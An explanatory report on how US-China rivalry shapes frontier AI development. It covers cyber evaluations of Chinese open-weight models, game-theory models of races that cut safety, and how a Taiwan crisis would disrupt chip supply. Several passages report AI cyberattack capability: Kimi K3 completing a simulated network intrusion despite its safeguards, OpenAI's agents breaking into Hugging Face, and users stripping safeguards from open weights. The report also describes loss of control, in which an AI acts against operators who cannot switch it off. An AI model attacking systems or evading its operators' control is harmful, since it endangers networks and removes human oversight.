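# How geopolitics affects frontier AI development and international cooperation on AI risk

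## What geopolitical context means for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its geopolitical context is the state of relations among the countries that build and use those models: how far their governments cooperate, whether they are in conflict, and how freely they trade in what AI needs. This context matters for safety because frontier models could cause harms that easily cross borders, while the two states with the most power to reduce those harms, the United States and China, are rivals.

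The harms fall roughly into three groups: misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Misuse is deliberate, such as using a model to break into a hospital's network or to get help with a dangerous pathogen. Accidents are damage that nobody wanted, from a model that makes errors or that people trusted with a job it could not do. Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it or switch it off. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, warns that AI could do serious and potentially even existential harm if governments do not intervene. An earlier study by the same office, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which drew on interviews and research from 2023, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat but reported that many experts thought one highly unlikely. Whether or not AI poses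 an existential threat, cyberattacks show why borders offer little protection from its harms.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network was an easy target, with no active defenders, and the evaluators gave the model a foothold inside. But Moonshot later published the model's weights, as TechInformed reported in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

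Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives users access only through an interface it controls, so it can watch for abuse, ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI explains in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that publishing the weights gives up those options permanently. Users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody monitors.

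One country's precautions do not protect it from another country's models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Even a compulsory version would bind American companies but not China's Moonshot. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) raises the possibility that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models outright, but a ban would stop American firms from using them, not criminals abroad. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself.

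### Cooperation, conflict and supply chains

The 2023 study lists four geopolitical factors that will shape AI and countries' ability to manage it together: agreement on regulation, levels of conflict, economic growth, and limits on trade in AI hardware. Growth matters here mainly because it funds chips and data centres. The other three factors make up the geopolitical context, and each is uncertain for its own reasons.

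Cooperation between governments covers shared rules, joint testing and emergency communication. It depends on how each government responds to the other, which can change when new leaders take office. The Government Office for Science notes that American policy shifted from prioritizing safety in 2023 to prioritizing growth in 2025. The 2026 summits produced some commitments, but in October of that year El Financiero described an odd split in which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed some form of slowdown, while neither Washington nor Beijing seemed ready for one.

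Conflict includes war, as well as crises and hostile cyber operations that stop short of war. Even governments that have prepared for a war find it hard to predict when it will start. A conflict's effect on AI is even harder to predict because it depends on which models exist when the conflict begins.

AI developers depend on supply chains for chips, energy and money. These supplies are uncertain partly because few companies make the critical parts and partly because governments can cut them off. Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring goods, software or services abroad, and in AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese developer of GLM had delayed its releases after the US Commerce Department tightened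 its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was meanwhile moving its software to chips from Huawei. Nobody yet knows whether the controls will do more to delay developers or to make them switch to other chips.

How rival powers will handle frontier AI is a case of what the Government Office for Science calls deep uncertainty, in which both the outcomes and the range of possible outcomes are unknown, and more data or calculation will not settle the matter. Insurers can price fire risk because decades of claims show roughly how many houses will burn, but there is no comparable record of rival powers handling a technology like this one. The term may overstate the uncertainty a little, since evidence can narrow parts of the question and forecasters do estimate probabilities. But they base those estimates on judgement, without a long run of similar cases.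 The office gives no odds for its own scenarios. It treats global cooperation as a critical uncertainty, a factor that strongly shapes the future and whose outcome nobody can predict with confidence.

The 2023 study named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as companies likely to build frontier models in the near future, with Amazon and Apple as possible entrants. It named no Chinese company. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' cost, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. The study's experts also expected, on balance, that open models would not catch up with the frontier laboratories. They have been right so far, though open models trail by only months.

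### Who builds frontier models, and what they depend on

American companies lead in frontier AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in late November 2026 with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles by combining many tests into one score, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Part of the gap comes from a recent change in the index's method that slightly set back Chinese models.

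*China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, divides China's developers into technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models. Most publish the weights of their best models, which attracts users but makes it hard to earn money. The six leading Chinese AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Government Office for Science expects spheres of influence led by the United States and China, and expects countries without a frontier developer to depend on their partnerships and on access to others' technology.

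The American and Chinese AI industries both need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that developers want most, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, largely in Taiwan. An interruption there would hurt developers in both countries. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

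The largest data centres use about as much electricity as a city, so power stations and grid connections limit how fast a country can add computing capacity. Building this infrastructure is also expensive, and capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Chinese start-ups have far less capital. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and raised money by listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

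Some American companies also depend on finished models from China. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among those that run Chinese models on local servers. The models appeal to them because of their price. In a test that asked several models to build the same online coffee shop, the job cost $11.91 with China's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

### How large the gap is

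Estimates of the American lead affect how much time American leaders think they have for caution. Some of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, while others, under similar names, compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap only because the best open models are now Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This method favours open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up.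 When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. In index points, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch says the true gap may be larger than this figure for two reasons. Leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the index cannot include those models. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose problems developers cannot see and train towards. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. On a public set of competition mathematics, the model scored 98.6 percent, against 99.5 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against 80.1. The two tests also differ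 in subject and difficulty, so the contrast is only suggestive.

AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber skills. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed American model from February on the short tasks and a model from the previous November on the longer attacks. AISI therefore estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

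Both models came from China, but AISI chose them as the likely leaders among open-weight models and did not test closed Chinese models, so its range does not quite measure China's lag. The range also covers only cybersecurity skills, and it does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that AISI saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI's evaluation is closer to a comparison between countries. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar on cyber tasks to an American model four months older, and similar overall to one about six months older.

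Later evidence suggests that the gap may have stopped narrowing. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test, but it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a set of 41 real browser flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did in about half the cases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models in general, assuming tighter controls remain effective. These figures come from different tests, so they should not be read as a single rising trend.

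Other accounts describe a much closer race. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, wrote in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had fallen to around 3 percent, and El Financiero described Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's best model. Both claims could be consistent with a lag of several months. Good models get similar scores on tests that most of them pass, so a small difference in points can reflect a long period of development. The hardest cyber tasks reveal differences between models that building a shop website does not.

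There is also disagreement about how much of China's position in AI comes from its own work. Many in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to gain some of its abilities. Several of the leading laboratories deny this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one of several ways to follow closely behind a leader, along with copying proven methods, reading published research and stealing secrets. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work in these ways. The second number is a guess about a hypothetical situation, but if it is even roughly right, the gap depends a good deal on what American companies release and how well they guard their work.

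It is less clear what a US lead over China is supposed to achieve. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. None of them had a clear answer. One open question is how rivalry affects cooperation on safety, and whether states that distrust each other can still agree on precautions they both need. Another concerns authoritarian states, whose rulers face no competitive elections and few independent checks from courts, press or legislature. If such a government made, copied or stole an AI advance, how could it use it against its rivals, including to interfere in their politics?

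## Why rivals may cut safety to stay ahead

Race dynamics are the pressure to develop or deploy AI faster and less carefully because a rival might get there first. A developer under this pressure may understand that it is endangering everyone, itself included, and still conclude that holding back would be worse. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when that conclusion is correct. Most of the numbers in their models are invented, but the models still show which features of a rivalry make the participants more reckless and which of those features somebody could change.

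### The race model

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has these parts:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- The range of capability (µ) shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions gains them little.
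- Safety (s) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Each unit of safety therefore costs a team one unit of speed.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds a rival's win, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- The lead (Δ) is the difference in capability between the top two teams, and n is the number of teams.

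Only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know both capabilities. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard must make up the whole lead by dropping precautions, so its own safety has to fall just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the laggard gets 1 − e when that happens, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

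s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e before the laggard has a reason to undercut it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief justification. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a limiting case of a more general model. The paper also shows that the laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is the enmity. If the lead is smaller than the enmity, this level of safety makes the two scores equal. The leader wins the tie but would lose if it took any more precautions.

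With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard can win by dropping its own safety to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3, or stand aside for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard would overtake, because its payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.36 from standing aside.

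Both teams would do better under an agreement to take every precaution. In the middle row, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.5, and the laggard 0.6 instead of 0.3. But the laggard could then break the agreement, cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win, for a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader knows this, so the laggard's promise alone will not persuade it to take full precautions.

Under the formula, either a larger lead or lower enmity would reduce the danger. The benefit of a larger lead is one argument for export controls. Armstrong and colleagues favour lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also find that extra teams usually increase the danger. With µ and e both equal to 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

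In other models, whether a larger lead is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. So people are most likely to argue for a safe lead when the rivals are bitter enemies, but the argument is weakest in that case.

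### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

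A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety could cause a disaster in a race it might have won anyway. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams have a reason to take more risk. When they also know each other's, even two strong teams will cut safety if they are close together. However, more information does not always increase the danger. With µ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know both, because a team that can see it is far behind may give up.

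Armstrong's model has no luck in it, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number they call decisiveness, m. If k is each side's capability minus its safety, side 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

Decisiveness, m, is how strongly a lead affects who wins the race. When m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A side that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time when m is 6 and about 99 percent of the time when m is 50. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a side's odds of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

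They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, gave the United States accurate information that a close rival was ahead, and it sped up a satellite programme to which it had given low priority. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. These cases fit the model, but its designers chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

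Frontier AI falls somewhere between public and private knowledge, because rivals can test only the models that a laboratory releases.

A more recent model suggests that more openness could help rivals slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and cannot react. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously, so each can slow down on the understanding that the other will too, and speed up if it does not. Hidden progress undermines this arrangement because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. The longer a firm can hide a new model, the more tempting this is. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

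The two results are compatible. Information is dangerous when it reveals a close race and the rivals can respond only by competing harder, but it helps when they are trying to keep a bargain and need to check each other's compliance.

### The security dilemma

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a given. Among states, it can grow out of the rivalry itself, even if neither side wants to dominate the other. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. No world government protects states, so each must protect itself and cannot be sure what its neighbours intend. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, explained why this happens more in some periods than in others. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, describes how states that want only security can still drive each other into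 competition and even war.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when a state can arm for defence in a way that looks different from preparing to attack. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. Engineers can use a model to find and fix flaws in their own country's software, and hackers can use the same model to find and exploit flaws in a rival's. A data centre that serves hospitals looks much like one that serves an army. It is less clear whether AI favours attack over defence, since defenders can use the same models.

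Emery-Xu and colleagues give two sources of enmity. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would endanger even a state on fairly good terms with the winner. They doubt that anyone would take great risks to finish a new fighter jet first, even against a bitter enemy. AI could be different if leaders believe it will bring a sudden jump in military power.

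In their model, a government that minds a disaster less than its rival takes fewer precautions, and the more careful government then cuts its own precautions to keep up. They suggest that autocracies may mind less, by analogy with war, where democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties. They offer no evidence about how autocracies treat AI.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think restraint is hopeless usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry.

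The following payoffs make a stag hunt. Each number is what one side gets, given what it does and what its rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A government does better by matching its rival. Holding back is worth 4, against 3 for racing, if the rival holds back, but racing is worth 2, against 0 for holding back, if the rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the choice depends on how much each government trusts the other. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least two-thirds. A government that put the chance at 60 percent would race, even though it liked mutual restraint best.

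If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival were 5 instead of 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would be the better choice at every value of p, however much each side trusted the other.

Governments can also change the payoffs within a stag hunt. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does less harm and mutual conflict does more. The required probability that a rival will also hold back would fall from two-thirds to one-half if the payoff for holding back alone were 1 instead of 0, or if the payoff for mutual racing were 1 instead of 2. Some strategists propose making racing less attractive by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres.

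The incentives for the United States and China to race or pause depend largely on how dangerous their leaders think advanced AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every valuable field. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the states think a catastrophe would do little harm, the only stable outcome is a race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm would be very great, both pause. Between these extremes, some cases are stag hunts, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In other cases, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the trailing state races to overtake it.

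Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because fear of catastrophe is growing. They cite open letters signed by prominent researchers and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is evidence of the views of scientists and the American public, not of leaders in Washington or Beijing. The paper also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which favours its conclusion. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

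Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern without assuming a single prize for finishing first. Their firms earn profits continuously, and both lose everything in a disaster, which becomes possible when capabilities get ahead of safety. Three numbers matter besides the danger itself:

- α is how much a firm's own progress adds to its profit.
- β is how much its rival's progress takes away.
- g is how fast safety improves, as a share of the fastest possible development speed.

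Firms race if the danger of an all-out race is below (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger is above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer stable. Between these limits, firms may either race or hold back. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example, the danger is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead considers slowing down for a while, although its rival will never slow. The firm keeps racing because it would get 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3396 if it slowed. Both firms would have been better off if they had held back together.

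In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, a modest danger may be harder to manage than a severe one, because neither firm has enough reason to stop. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, since each firm then gives up less by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### What people do in an experimental race

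Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants competed in pairs. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

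The researchers found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although they had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Participants who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

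The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the patterns. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the person who took it, whereas in the race models a disaster hurts everyone. Still, the participants' reactions to an opponent's last move suggest that one visible lapse in safety could lead to others.

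### Whether safety costs speed

All these models assume that caution slows a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that may lose customers to a less careful competitor if it delays a release for more testing. It adds that countries may face a similar choice if they think others are not taking comparable precautions. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show how much time safety precautions add.

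Some safety work probably speeds a developer up. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, a reader objected to the Armstrong model, arguing that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Customers will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes their files. But this incentive covers only faults that users notice, so it does much less to prevent rare disasters or harm to people who are not customers.

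What companies give up for safety also depends on the kind of precaution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their compute among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. At full speed, they devote 5 percent of their compute to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. A shared limit on research that lengthens the most dangerous period from 18 to 69 months lowers it to 4.1 percent.

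The starting risk of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. The comparison is more informative than the figures. In this model, most of the protection comes from taking longer, because safety researchers have more time to learn before each stronger model arrives. If that is right, taking longer is the most valuable precaution but also the hardest for a company in a race to take.

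### Whether there is one finish line

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to succeed wins everything that matters. If the winner's advantage is small or brief, teams fear losing less, enmity falls, and the leader can take more safety precautions. Roussel and colleagues find the same when they reduce the value of winning.

So far, leads in AI have lasted only months. Gan shows that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, companies publish more slowly and share less, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

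Even in a race without a finish line, rivals may cut safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms may keep racing for a series of temporary advantages. If there is no single winner, more than one developer can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk in their model, as well as the winner's, both sides took less care because each received less of the benefit of its own caution. A future system that could rapidly improve itself might also create a finish line where none exists today, and leaders who expect such a system will act as if the line were already there.

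### Whether governments or companies are racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence as a contest between the United States and China, but lists as a limitation that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. Roussel and colleagues defend a two-state model because so much of the world's computing power and talent is in two countries. Yet companies make most daily decisions about training and testing, and American companies compete with each other as well as with China.

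A deal between Washington and Beijing would not slow American companies unless Washington made them comply. In Gan's model, if one company slows to the pace that all three companies would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Gan argues that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

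Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have publicly supported some form of slowdown, but this doesn't show whether they are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if the others did, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep racing whatever the others did. A company in either situation would call for restraint, because it would gain if its rivals slowed down. How companies act when they could pull ahead unnoticed would be better evidence.

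### Whether China is in the same race

Many American arguments against slowing down assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Another view is that China mainly wants its companies and public services to use AI widely, a goal that depends more on having cheap, reliable models than on being first.

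The behaviour of Chinese developers fits this view reasonably well. Most of them publish their model weights, which a company guarding a decisive advantage would be unlikely to do. But a company that was behind, short of compute and trying to attract users might also publish its weights, so the practice is weak evidence of what that company would do if it took the lead.

Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited the plan to argue that if the United States alone paused, China would gain an enormous advantage. Wu's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company has the same ambition as its American rivals, but not that the Chinese government shares it or would refuse a mutual pause.

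If China is mainly pursuing AI adoption, the United States has more room for caution than the race models suggest, because China is less likely to abandon safety to overtake it. But even a government focused on using AI in factories and hospitals may start racing if it worries that an American lead threatens its military.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. In the stag hunt, if American officials keep saying that they must win, Chinese leaders will lower their estimate of the chance that the United States would hold back. Once that estimate falls below two-thirds, racing becomes their better choice. American officials can then cite China's response as proof that they were right.

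Exaggerated claims about progress can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if governments believe success is near and certain, they will expect a small cut in safety to decide the race.

Rhetoric is probably only part of the cause. The two countries were rivals before anyone spoke of an AI race, and each has practical reasons to want better models. If a race is already under way, avoiding the word will not end it, and a leader who ignored the race could be caught unprepared. The case for more careful language is strongest when a rival's intentions are uncertain, as China's are.

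The United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it mistakenly feared that Germany would get there first. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the danger, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore not be enough to stop a race once it has begun.

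## How wars and crises disrupt AI development and diplomacy

A war could cut off the chips that AI developers need, end the talks in which governments might agree on precautions, or give armies an urgent use for AI that they would not limit or discuss. The race models omit these effects because they assume that conditions outside the race stay constant. AI progress could also cause a war, if a government decided to attack before a rival's lead became decisive.

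### What a war over Taiwan would do to chip supply

China claims Taiwan as its territory and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says Beijing has begun using military exercises to rehearse a blockade.

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chip production range from 62 to 92 percent, partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan had 62 percent of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing, in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 92 percent but takes the figure from a 2021 source. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90 percent of advanced production, which is the company's share, not Taiwan's. The higher figures are probably the better guide for AI because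 TSMC makes the leading AI processors.

TSMC has started making chips in the United States, but a blockade of Taiwan would still keep them from being made into finished AI processors. A frontier AI processor combines pieces of silicon called logic dies with stacks of very fast memory, and joining them takes a difficult process called advanced packaging. TSMC's Arizona factory now makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, every one of them is still shipped to Taiwan, because all of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging is there. The American plants that could do this work instead will not start production before 2028.

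Advanced packaging would probably be the tightest limit. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of it in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies. In a shortage, they could try to outbid phone makers for dies made outside Taiwan, but they would have almost nowhere to package them.

Bloomberg Economics modelled several outcomes and estimated the change in GDP in the first year:

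| Scenario | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Full blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. These figures optimistically assume that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither side strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. Other assumptions push the estimate up, such as a blockade that lasts a full year. Bloomberg Economics expects that a blockade would end much sooner. It considers higher tension the most likely of its scenarios and gives war and a full blockade low probabilities.

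In the blockade scenario, chip stocks would run out within weeks. Reopening the sea lanes would not immediately restore supply, even if the factories were undamaged. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die takes about 16 weeks to get from manufacture to shipment in a processor, and Bloomberg Economics thinks idle factories could need months to restart exports.

None of these estimates covers the loss to AI training, but it can be roughly estimated. Developers could keep training and running models on the chips already in data centres, but they could not add many more. *Artificial Intelligence* cites research showing that the compute used for training has doubled roughly every six months. If all that growth came from new chips, a year without them would leave the largest training runs at a quarter of the size they would otherwise have reached. The real loss would be smaller, since companies could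 train for longer or reassign chips that serve customers. Rental prices would probably rise sharply, which would be hardest on start-ups, universities and small safety groups, since they tend to rent their compute.

How long this would last is very uncertain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post whose author calls it mostly speculation, cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world processor output falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead in compute, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips and the United States would stop selling it American ones. China could also use a blockade to bargain, for instance by demanding access to TSMC's technology or an end to export controls.

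In Gan's model, most of the protection from a slower pace of AI development came from giving safety researchers more time. A war would change how people used that time. According to the forum post, if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, the result would be secret state projects and attacks on chip factories and data centres, with "little room for safety research". A two-year delay with rival armies in control of the laboratories could easily do less for safety than six months of peace.

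### What the Iran war has done to AI supplies

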